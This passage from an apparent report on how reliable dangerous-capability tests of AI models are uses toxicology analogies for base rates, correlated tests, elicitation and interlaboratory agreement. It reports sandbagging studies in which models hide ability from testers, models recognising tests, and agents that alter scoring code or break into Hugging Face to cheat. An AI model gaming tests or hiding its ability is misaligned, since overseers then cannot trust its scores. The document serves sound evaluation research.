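At a base rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 models would include 20 hazardous ones, and the test would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 harmless models, so only 18 of the 116 flags would be right. Of the 884 models it cleared, 99.8 per cent would be harmless, which is only slightly higher than the 98 per cent among all 1,000 models.

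Working with odds is often quicker. A flag from this test multiplies the odds of hazard by *s*/(1 − *c*), here 9, so odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. A clear result divides the odds by *c*/(1 − *s*), also 9.

Nobody knows the base rate for frontier models, and it has probably changed. If hardly any of the models released in 2023 could have given serious help with a biological weapon, most flags then would have been false alarms. If most new models can give such help, developers are closer to the bottom row of the table, where nearly a third of the models that the test clears are hazardous. They could then be much less confident that a model it clears is safe, even though the test is just as accurate.

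### When any positive counts

A developer with several tests might treat a model as hazardous if any one of them flags it. Suppose there are five tests, each with 90 per cent specificity, and their errors are independent. A harmless model passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the tests wrongly flag 41 per cent of harmless models.

Other rules give very different results. If the five tests also have 90 per cent sensitivity and the base rate is 2 per cent, the figures are as follows:

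| Rule for flagging a model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged models that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| Any of five tests | over 99.9% | 59% | 5% |
| At least three of five | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| All five tests | 59% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Requiring three flags looks like the obvious choice, but those excellent figures depend on the tests being independent, which real tests seldom are.

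Toxicologists have found that treating a chemical as positive when any one of several tests is positive can produce many false positives. In 2005, Kirkland and colleagues examined how a battery of three laboratory tests performed on a database of more than 700 chemicals. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, the battery detected 93 per cent of rodent carcinogens, but about 80 per cent of the 177 non-carcinogens also tested positive at least once. If half the chemicals in a collection were carcinogens, a positive result from this battery would raise the probability that a chemical was a carcinogen only from 50 to 54 per cent.

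The high rate of false alarms came partly from the rule for combining results and partly from the tests themselves. Three independent tests with 90 per cent specificity would raise a false alarm for 27 per cent of harmless chemicals, far below Kirkland's figure of 80 per cent. To reach that figure, three equally specific and independent tests would each need a specificity of only about 58 per cent. If their false alarms tended to coincide, the tests' specificity must have been even lower. Experts at a European workshop in 2006 therefore recommended changes to the tests, such as using cells with intact DNA repair and lowering the highest doses.

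When a positive result on any test counts as a positive overall, one weak test can add many false alarms. If the errors in ICI's comparison of six tests had been independent, this rule would have cleared 91 per cent of the harmless chemicals with the best two tests and only 29 per cent with all six.

The threat model can suggest a better rule. Jo and Wilson describe models of ability in which a task requires several skills together, and others in which any one skill is enough. If an attacker needs help with both planning and laboratory work, an AI model that can only plan is not enough, so it makes sense to require a flag on both. If there are two separate routes to the same harm, a flag on either should count. But requiring every flag makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed, because a miss on any one test is enough, as in the bottom row of the table.

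Another option is to follow up a flag with a more expensive test, as toxicologists do when they give a chemical to live animals after a positive result in the laboratory. This removes false alarms, but a correct flag may be dismissed if the follow-up misses the hazard. For years, a common follow-up was a test for signs of DNA repair in the livers of treated rats. *Clarification of some aspects related to genotoxicity assessment*, a 2017 opinion for the European Food Safety Authority by Hardy, Benford and colleagues, examined 77 carcinogens that had tested positive in the Ames test and had also gone through the liver test. The liver test missed 31 of them, so dismissing Ames results whenever the liver test was negative would have cleared 40 per cent of these carcinogens.

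Hardy and colleagues recommended that laboratories stop using the liver test and that regulators no longer accept its old negative results without question. AI developers who send flagged models to a trial with volunteers should expect the same difficulty. If the first test catches 90 per cent of hazardous models and the trial confirms 60 per cent of those, the two together catch 54 per cent of hazardous models.

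### Tests that are wrong together

Suppose two of the 90 per cent tests flag a model and the base rate is 2 per cent. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model is hazardous rises to 62 per cent. If they always make the same errors, the probability stays at 16 per cent, the same as after one flag. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5 among models with the same true status, the probability is 24 per cent. Even a moderate overlap in errors therefore removes most of the benefit of the second test.

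There is good evidence that scores on different capability tests are strongly correlated. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and found the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination, which they treated as a measure of general capability, accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores. They then checked how closely results on various safety tests were correlated with it. On tests of weaponisation risk, more capable models scored as less safe because they had more hazardous knowledge.

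Studies of newer models have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor explained 79 per cent for a set of frontier models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found 66 per cent. Ten benchmarks with this much in common are closer to one or two independent tests than to ten.

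*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, reports a second component on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out, with strong coding but weak vision and mathematics. A developer who relied only on a general score could therefore miss a specialised ability. Apart from the weaponisation measures, most of this evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, so it is less certain how closely a typical set of dangerous-capability tests follows general capability.

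A high correlation between scores does not show that the tests share errors, since two perfect tests for the same danger would agree completely. If general capability is what makes a model dangerous, a cheap general benchmark would do nearly as well as the battery. But if danger depends on something else, such as the ability to guide a novice through an experiment, a model that lacks it but answers exam questions well will cause the same false alarm on several question sets.

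Tests of what a model agrees to do, or does unprompted, overlap less than capability tests do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results, one of them for how strictly a model refuses requests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22 and no sound basis for inferring a common safety factor. Adding tests of behaviour to capability tests may therefore provide more information than adding another set of capability questions. But low correlation alone does not show that a test adds useful information, because a test that measured only noise would also correlate poorly with the others.

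A large number of questions doesn't guarantee breadth either. In *FUSE*, a set of tests for chemical and biological misuse, 3,469 of the 3,773 knowledge questions cover general science that an attacker would need first. Most of the material on operational misuse is in its two smaller parts, on refusals and harmful answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into the categories of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

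### How little a few cases can show

A test with thousands of questions can measure one model's score precisely and still leave the test's predictive value unknown. The sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity is the number of models whose true status is known, not the number of questions, so a longer test cannot make up for having only a few such models.

The tables by Hardy and colleagues show how misleading small numbers can be. They compare three animal tests used to follow up a positive Ames result: the liver test, a test for mutations in genetically modified rodents, and the comet assay, which detects broken DNA. The last column gives the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for specificity.

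| Test | Carcinogens flagged | Non-carcinogens cleared | Range for true specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver DNA repair | 46 of 77 | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| Mutations in modified rodents | 67 of 76 | 1 of 1 | 2.5–100% |
| Comet assay | 52 of 57 | 5 of 9 | 21–86% |

The rodent mutation test has a specificity of 100 per cent because it cleared the only harmless chemical in its sample. Its sensitivity is far better established, with a range of about 79 to 94 per cent. The specificity ranges for the other two tests overlap too much to tell from these data which is better at clearing harmless chemicals, although the figures themselves are quite different.

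Harmless chemicals were scarce partly because they are harder to certify. The database counted a chemical as a carcinogen if it caused tumours in one sex of either rats or mice, but as harmless only after negative results in both sexes of both species. The same imbalance is likely with AI, because Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing a task is weaker evidence than completing one.

Comparisons also go wrong when the tests are run on different items. The liver test had a sensitivity of 60 per cent and the rodent mutation test 88 per cent, but on the 19 carcinogens put through all three tests, the figures were 68 and 74 per cent. Hardy and colleagues cautioned that these heavily studied chemicals were mostly powerful carcinogens, so this comparison was biased too.

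A clean record can be just as weak. Suppose that 20 models pass a battery and none of them later causes a harmful event. If the true rate among passing models is *p*, and the models are independent, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A developer would need about 300 independent models without an event to bring this upper limit below 1 per cent.

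Models are seldom independent, because developers build new versions from old ones and train different models on much of the same data. Statisticians often adjust for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each family and *r* the correlation within it. If the 20 models come from four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, they count as about seven independent models, and the upper limit rises to roughly 36 per cent. If members of a family always behave alike, the 20 count as only four, and the limit is 53 per cent.

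### Better tests or more screening

Drug companies also choose between improving a test and running it on more candidate drugs. Inflation-adjusted research costs per drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, although in theory faster screening should have lowered them. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) suggest that the tests may have become worse at predicting what happens in patients, and they model how much this could matter.

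In the model, every drug candidate has a score *Y* on a laboratory screen and a true value *R*, such as its success in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation ρ between them represents the screen's predictive validity. A company keeps candidates whose score reaches a threshold *y*, and a candidate is truly good if *R* reaches another threshold *r*. The share of kept candidates that are good is

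positive predictive value = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

Screening more candidates lets a company set *y* higher and keep only the best. Suppose 1 in 100 candidates is truly good and the company keeps 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 34 per cent. Screening ten times as many candidates, and keeping 1 in 100,000, raises it to about 46 per cent. Increasing the correlation to 0.6 instead raises the predictive value to 52 per cent. Scannell and Bosley found that an increase of 0.1 in the correlation beat a tenfold increase in screening over much of the range they examined.

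They also looked at candidates that had to pass several tests. With a single test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, it took 14 candidates to find each good one. With two tests, it took 33 when all the correlations, including the one between the tests, were 0.7. With three tests, it took 70 when all the correlations were 0.6. Adding a second test could even lower the positive predictive value if it correlated strongly with the first test but weakly with the outcome. Candidates that pass both tests are then selected mainly for whatever the tests share, which may have little to do with success in patients.

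The model assumes that the company selects a few candidates from a large pool in which good ones are rare. Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with distributions other than bell curves, but they warn that the numbers change when good candidates are common. They present the decline in predictive validity as a hypothesis. Their model shows that such a decline could have cancelled out the gains from faster screening, but it doesn't show that this happened.

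A developer with a handful of frontier models is in a different position, because it cannot screen 10,000 of them and keep the best. It has to reach a judgment on each one, and testing more models does not make that judgment any more reliable. Hazardous models may not be rare either. If half of all models are hazardous and the developer flags the higher-scoring half, the formula reduces to

positive predictive value = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

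Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 now improves the positive predictive value only from 67 to 70 per cent. Better tests still help, since a correlation of 0.9 would give 86 per cent, but a small improvement has a dramatic effect only when the search is for something rare. Drug companies also worry most about bad candidates that look good, because later trials are expensive, whereas a developer arguing for safety worries more about a hazardous model that passes.

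An improvement of 0.1 in a test's correlation with harm would be hard to detect. With ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.19 to 0.86, and narrowing the margin to 0.1 either way would take more than 200 models. Even in drug discovery, where there are many more cases to learn from, Scannell and Bosley describe estimates of predictive validity as educated guesses at best. Their advice that a new test should have a plausible link to the outcome and a low correlation with the tests already in use still applies to AI.

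### What the errors cost

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a hazardous model and *F* the cost of a false alarm, such as a delayed release or safeguards that obstruct legitimate users. If a model has probability *p* of being hazardous after testing, leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting unnecessarily has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is cheaper when

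*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever *p*, the probability that a model is hazardous, exceeds 1 per cent. With the 90 per cent test and a base rate of 2 per cent, *p* is about 16 per cent for a flagged model and about 0.2 per cent for a cleared one, so the developer should act only on the flagged model.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Even a model that the test clears has a higher chance than that of being dangerous, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent, and even a flagged model does not warrant added safeguards. For this test and base rate, the result can change the decision only if a miss is between about 5 and 441 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can make this calculation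 before running the test. If no plausible result would change its decision, it should find a better test or act without one.

Many tests give a score rather than a yes or no, so the developer has to choose a threshold above which a model is flagged as hazardous. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous models but also flags more harmless ones. The expected loss is lowest when the threshold is the score at which the probability of hazard equals *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss. Toxicologists make a similar choice when results are unclear. Hardy and colleagues counted equivocal results as positive, as a precaution, and warned that adjusting a battery of tests to reduce false alarms may make it miss substances that damage DNA.

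Each response needs its own threshold, because a false alarm that leads to another week of testing does far less damage than one that stops a release. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted, because the developer bears most of the losses from false alarms, while many of the people harmed by a miss would be outsiders. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore set the threshold higher than the public would want.

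## Whether a test brings out what the model can do

A threshold is useful only if the score reflects what the model can do, but the score also depends on how hard the testers tried. On a 2024 benchmark for exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded with only 5 per cent of flaws of one common type. According to Barnett and Thiergart, another team then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

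A developer that had taken 5 per cent as the limit of the model's ability would have badly underestimated it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that almost succeeds at each part of a dangerous task may get what it lacks from information in its instructions, so near misses are not reassuring either.

This case refutes the strict premise that a model lacks any capability it does not show in testing. A weaker premise would be enough for developers, that little remains to be found after a serious effort at elicitation. Whether that is true depends on how much elicitation usually adds to a model's measured capability.

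### What each part of elicitation adds

The prompt and the tools are the easiest things to improve. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers spent two weeks improving both for a leading model, and its success rate on their cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new prompt and tools, the model also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, to reach a 25 per cent success rate. Because the institute changed the prompt and the tools together, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

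Prompting alone has unpredictable effects on test scores. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested several models with sixteen sets of instructions, some of which, such as Bible verses, should have made no difference. Some of these irrelevant prompts raised scores, and different models responded to different prompts. A tester who uses one fixed prompt for every model will therefore bring out more of some models' ability than others'.

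A missing tool can also lower a model's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a team that raised a cybersecurity score by 10 per cent just by installing software packages that the benchmark's standard set-up lacked.

Testers also decide how many attempts a model gets. They often count a task as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use a standard formula to estimate how likely this is for a task on which *c* out of *n* runs succeeded:

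chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If 2 of 12 runs succeed, the chance of at least one success is 17 per cent with one attempt and 77 per cent with six. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of o3, Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes allowed 10 for o1. Scores from those tests would not be comparable even if the tasks were identical.

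Each additional attempt at a task tends to help less than the one before, but the total gain can still be large. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, would need 367 attempts at each task to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level security exercises. Whether an attacker could make that many attempts depends on the target. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws can try as often as they like, but a live system may lock them out or alert its defenders after a few failures.

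A larger computing budget lets a model work longer on each attempt and lets an attacker improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end chip to improve an agent built on a fairly small downloadable model. They tried five approaches, including more attempts, longer runs and training the model on its own successes. The agent's score on a set of security exercises for secondary-school students rose by more than 40 per cent of its starting value, without help from a stronger model or any outside information. There were only 36 exercises, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

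Extra training can have a large effect or almost none. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing requests, and then to do better in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of roughly 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues think the model improved in biology mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though it had been trained specifically for that task.

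In cybersecurity, the training produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the team's other methods added at most four percentage points. The model had never refused these tasks, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It also scored zero on attacks against simulated networks unless it got hints, with or without the training. Because that score stayed at zero despite a serious attempt to raise it, it is better evidence of the model's ability than the zero in biology, which was caused by refusals.

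Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon, so the second zero may reflect those weaknesses rather than a lack of security knowledge. If so, a later model that was merely more persistent could do much better at these tasks without knowing more about security.

### Allowing for what testers missed

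Testers can allow for the possibility that a test misses some of what a model can do by setting an alert threshold below the level they consider dangerous. Google's alert thresholds leave such a gap, and Anthropic's first safety policy also discussed a safety buffer. Deciding how large the gap should be is much harder. The UK AI Security Institute warns that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build a special scaffold or use as much computing power as it could. It does not estimate the size of the shortfall.

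One way to estimate the safety margin is to look at how much extra work has raised the same model's scores on similar tasks. If the dangerous level is a score of 50 per cent and better scaffolds typically add 10 points, the warning threshold should be 40. But a margin based on typical gains doesn't protect against unusually large ones, and a margin wide enough for the GPT-4 Turbo case would have been 66 points, too wide to be of any use. Gains also change over time. On SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, the institute found that the best outside scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40 per cent in late 2024, and that this advantage had since shown signs of shrinking.

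For the computing budget, testers can do better than a guess. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million:

score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens then adds *b* points. Suppose *b* is 12 (an invented figure) and testers are limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, as in the institute's comparison of scaffolds. To estimate the score for an attacker who could use 50 million, they should add 12 × log₁₀ 20, or about 16 points. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100 per cent, so the estimate is reasonable only within the measured range.

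Wallace and colleagues avoided choosing a number by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. They used special training to push gpt-oss's capabilities as far as they could. o3 had received no such training, which made the comparison more cautious, and gpt-oss still did worse overall. But the comparison relied on the earlier judgment about o3, and they acknowledge that they may not have reached gpt-oss's maximum capabilities, because their training sets were small and their tools simple.

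### Testing the testers

Toxicologists could measure the sensitivity of the Ames test because they already knew that some chemicals caused cancer. AI testers can do something similar with models whose hidden ability is known in advance. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, did this as a game between two teams. The first team prepared five models. Two scored well below their true ability on at least one test, by an amount the team had measured. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. The second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which were which.

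The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two with hidden ability, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second round, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the model they had missed. They still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

The testers had done better in an easier practice game, where they caught one of two models with hidden ability and cleared all three harmless ones. Across that game and the first round of the harder one, they caught 2 of 4 models with hidden ability, a sensitivity of 50 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 93 per cent). Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models and one team of testers.

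Hidden ability was much easier to bring out than to detect. In the harder game, training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both models with hidden ability, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only afterwards, because the testers had run out of time. The training was less useful for telling the models apart, since harmless ones sometimes gained 10 points as well. One of the models with hidden ability gained about 35 points on a security test, although its makers had measured a gap of only 13. The rest was presumably new learning, so the gain was larger than the ability the model had been hiding.

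A developer arguing that a model is safe can tolerate that error more easily than a miss. The bigger problem is that the demonstration had to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks did not work reliably. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can demonstrate a skill no human has or an attack no one has thought of. Both models in the harder game also came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues caution that ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than ability a model fails to show for other reasons.

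Checking whether a method can recover a known hidden ability is still the closest thing AI testers have to a positive control, and they could do it more widely. A laboratory that reports a negative result could also report whether its methods recovered such an ability in a similar model on a similar task. Otherwise, readers have to trust that the elicitation was good.

### When a model recognises the test

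Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Testers can look for this evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. This takes little effort, but it misses any recognition that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Testers can also ask a model to sort a mixture of test and real conversations, which measures whether it can tell the difference, but not whether it does so unprompted.

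Neither method measures how much recognizing the test changes a model's score. To measure that, testers have to run the same task with and without the signs that it is a test, such as an obviously invented company name, and compare the results. They can remove only the signs they have noticed, so a small difference may just mean that they missed the important ones.

Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score. A model that takes a security exercise for a trap may refuse to continue, and most scoring systems count a refusal as a failure. Another model may see that the exercise is harmless and do work it would refuse to do against a real company, so the score overstates what an attacker could get from the released version. In a few of the transcripts the UK AI Security Institute examined, models noticed the test and acted differently. A model might also do badly on purpose, but the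 institute's automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts found none in which a model reasoned about doing so.

The error can go in either direction, so adding a margin will not correct it. Testers can make the test harder to distinguish from real use, or report how much the score changed when they tried to.

### Leaked questions, faulty tasks and shortcuts

Scores can also be too high. If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. According to surveys reviewed by Ulurmak and Kurban, this exposure makes models look better at handling new problems than they are. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the exact solutions to security exercises in other people's online write-ups.

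Wallace and colleagues guarded against this by blocking every website they could find that had solutions to their exercises, and any page that contained an answer. They saw no cheating. For biology, they used new questions about protocols from scientists' own laboratories that were not available online. New questions of this kind protect better, but they take experts' time and stay useful only while they are private.

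Faulty tasks can raise a score by accepting wrong answers or lower it by being impossible to solve. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 exercises in one security benchmark because they were unsolvable. No agent could have scored more than 90 per cent on the original version.

These errors can cancel out. Let *L* be the share of tasks whose answers the agent can find somewhere, *F* the share that are impossible, and θ the agent's true success rate on the rest. Then

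score = *L* + (1 − *L* − *F*)θ

Suppose a model's true success rate is 40 per cent, but 10 per cent of the answers have leaked and another 15 per cent of the tasks are impossible. The model will still score 40 per cent because the two errors cancel out, even though a quarter of the tasks don't measure its ability. Fixing only one of the problems would make the score wrong.

Agents also pass tests in ways the designers did not intend. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents altered the scoring code so that it reported success, or looked at a later version of a program that already contained the fix they were supposed to write. Such a pass is simply an error on a programming test, but it is harder to interpret on a cybersecurity test, because finding an unexpected way around an obstacle is much of what a hacker does. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test,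 for example, the break-in was itself strong evidence of dangerous ability. Testers should remove such a pass from the score for the original task but keep it as evidence of what the model can do.

### What full transcripts reveal

Testers cannot tell any of these cases from genuine success or failure by the pass rate alone. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that testers have to examine the logs, the full record of what an agent received, did and submitted. They read hundreds of logs and checked the patterns they found against reports from testing organisations. They catalogue ways in which scores can be too high or too low, but do not estimate how common each one is.

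Their detailed example is τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark in which agents handle 50 requests from simulated passengers. The researchers counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They used the logs of 13 models to find failures that the agent didn't seem to have caused, and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's own rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the scoring. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

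Those two averages imply that agents solved fewer than 2 per cent of the faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark. However, the automated part of the search looked only at runs marked as failures, so it could find agents that had wrongly failed but not those that had wrongly passed. The correction could therefore hardly have lowered the average score.

Readers of the logs don't always agree on which tasks to flag. In the first round of checking, two language models flagged 35 and 33 of the 50 tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues settled on 25 after checking by hand. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24, and agreed with them on 41 of the 50. Other readers would therefore have produced a somewhat different corrected score, though any of them would have found a serious problem.

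Reading transcripts has also changed how testers interpret dangerous-capability results. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity test because some models refused the task and others quietly stopped working on it. From the scores alone, they might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

To see how much a behaviour affects a score, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often it occurs in passes and in failures. If agents try to cheat mainly on tasks they go on to fail, the cheating has not inflated the score much, though it may be worrying for other reasons.

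### How much of this a real user would get

Strong elicitation can overstate what people would get from a model in practice. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, and used OpenAI's best training methods. They note that even assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice would get far less from the model, and may have trouble using even what an ordinary chatbot offers.

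But once somebody has built a good scaffold or removed the refusals from a downloadable model, others can copy the result. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many such models. Wei and colleagues needed only one chip for a working day to make their improvements. Models that stay on a company's servers are harder to alter, though the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. One of these attacks took experts more than seven hours to develop, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

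It would help if testers reported two scores, one with an ordinary user's set-up and one with the strongest elicitation the testers could manage. If both are low, a developer has a reasonable argument that people could not do much harm with the model. If only the second is high, the danger depends on who the attackers are and how much help they can get, which a trial with real users can begin to measure. For a model acting on its own, only the second score matters, because no user has to draw out its abilities.

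## Whether different laboratories get the same result

Two laboratories can test the same model and report different scores because they used different prompts, tools or scoring rules. Someone who sees only one score cannot tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the laboratory's methods. Chemists and toxicologists measure how much results vary between laboratories with a *ring trial*, in which several laboratories test the same items by the same protocol. Government institutes have run joint exercises on AI models since 2024, but not yet a full ring trial of a dangerous capability.

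### How a ring trial works

The organisers first write a protocol that a laboratory new to the test could follow, including the number of repeat runs and the rule for scoring them. They send every laboratory identical samples under code numbers, as in the ICI study. Each laboratory runs each sample several times without seeing the others' results, then sends all its data to a statistician.

The statistician separates two kinds of variation. Repeat runs in one laboratory differ slightly even when the staff change nothing. The laboratories' averages also differ, for instance because one has a more generous scorer. Let σ_r be the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of repeat runs within a laboratory, and σ_L the standard deviation between laboratories. Then

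σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

The reproducibility variance, σ_R², is the sum of the variance between laboratories, σ_L², and the variance within a laboratory, σ_r². It describes how much a single result would vary if it could come from any of the laboratories. Statisticians estimate σ_L² by subtracting σ_r²/*n* from the variance of the laboratories' averages, where *n* is the number of repeat runs in each laboratory. They subtract this term because chance variation within a laboratory also affects its average.

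Suppose scores on a capability test have a standard deviation of 8 points between laboratories and 3 points within them, so that σ_R is √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5 points. One laboratory gives a model 60 points, and another gives a different model 50. The difference between two such results has a standard deviation of √2 × 8.5, or about 12 points, so two equally capable models would score 10 or more points apart about 41 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the first model is more capable. If one laboratory had tested both models, and its habits affected both equally, two equally capable models would score that far apart only about 2 per cent of the time.

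Running the test more times would hardly reduce the total uncertainty. Averaging 25 runs per model would cut each laboratory's own random variation from 3 points to 0.6, but the 8 points between laboratories would remain. A laboratory that calculates its margin of error only from its own repeat runs therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The same variation affects whether a model scores above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 50 points, a model that would average 55 across all laboratories has a 28 per cent chance of scoring below 50 in a single run at a randomly chosen one. For a model that would average 70, the chance is about 1 per cent. Laboratories will therefore disagree mostly about models near the threshold, which are also the ones developers most need to classify correctly.

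### The rabbit tests and what followed

Toxicologists learned how much results can differ between laboratories from the Draize test, which scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration devised in 1944. A technician puts a substance in a rabbit's eye or on its skin, then scores damage such as redness and swelling. In one comparison, laboratories tested an American shampoo that millions of people had used for years. One laboratory reported that it was safe, while another's results suggested it might be too irritating to sell.

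In *Study of intra- and interlaboratory variability* (1971), Weil and Scala compared results from about two dozen laboratories that had tested the same substances on rabbits' eyes and skin. Some laboratories rated a substance among the most irritating in the set while others rated it among the least. Weil and Scala advised regulators not to make the existing procedures standard in new regulations.

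More recent work suggests that some of the variation comes from the rabbits themselves. According to *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay*, mild and moderate irritants each had less than a 50 per cent chance of being classified the same way in a repeat test. Results were more consistent when the researchers used only two categories. *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation* estimated that, in one collection of past results, about 12 per cent of the chemicals classed as reversible eye irritants could have been classed as harmless because of the test's own variability. As with the rodent cancer studies, this variability made it harder to judge substitutes for the test. The Danish EPA, for example, describes a cosmetics-industry study that assessed alternatives partly by how well they agreed with the rabbit scores.

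Toxicologists gradually built a formal system for validating new tests. In Europe, *A modular approach to the ECVAM principles on test validity* (Hartung and colleagues, 2004) divided the evidence into seven modules. Researchers could complete most of these separately and use existing data, instead of running one large study.

| Module | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Test definition | Does the test have a stated purpose, a rationale and a complete protocol? |
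| Within-laboratory variability | Does one laboratory get the same result again? |
| Transferability | Can another laboratory learn to run the test? |
| Between-laboratory variability | Do several laboratories agree? |
| Predictive capacity | How well do the results match the reference outcome? |
| Applicability domain | For which kinds of item does the test work? |
| Performance standards | What must a similar test achieve to count as equivalent? |

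In Guidance Document 34 (2005), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development set out similar principles for its member countries. It asks for a detailed protocol, evidence that results are reproducible within and between laboratories, and results for reference chemicals, with enough of them tested with their identities hidden by codes to prevent bias. It also expects the supporting data to be open to expert review.

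The modules separate agreement from prediction because a test can have one without the other. A European study of five candidate tests for skin irritation found two not reproducible enough. The other three gave consistent results within and between laboratories but did not predict the irritancy of the study's 20 chemicals well enough. Likewise, agreement between laboratories on a model's virology exam score would not show that the model can help a novice grow a virus.

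Poor agreement does limit prediction, though. Suppose that models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and σ_R is 8.5 points, as in the example above. The correlation between a single result and any later outcome can then be at most

√[12² / (12² + 73)] ≈ 0.81

Better agreement between laboratories would raise this ceiling, but the actual correlation could still be zero.

### Joint tests by government institutes

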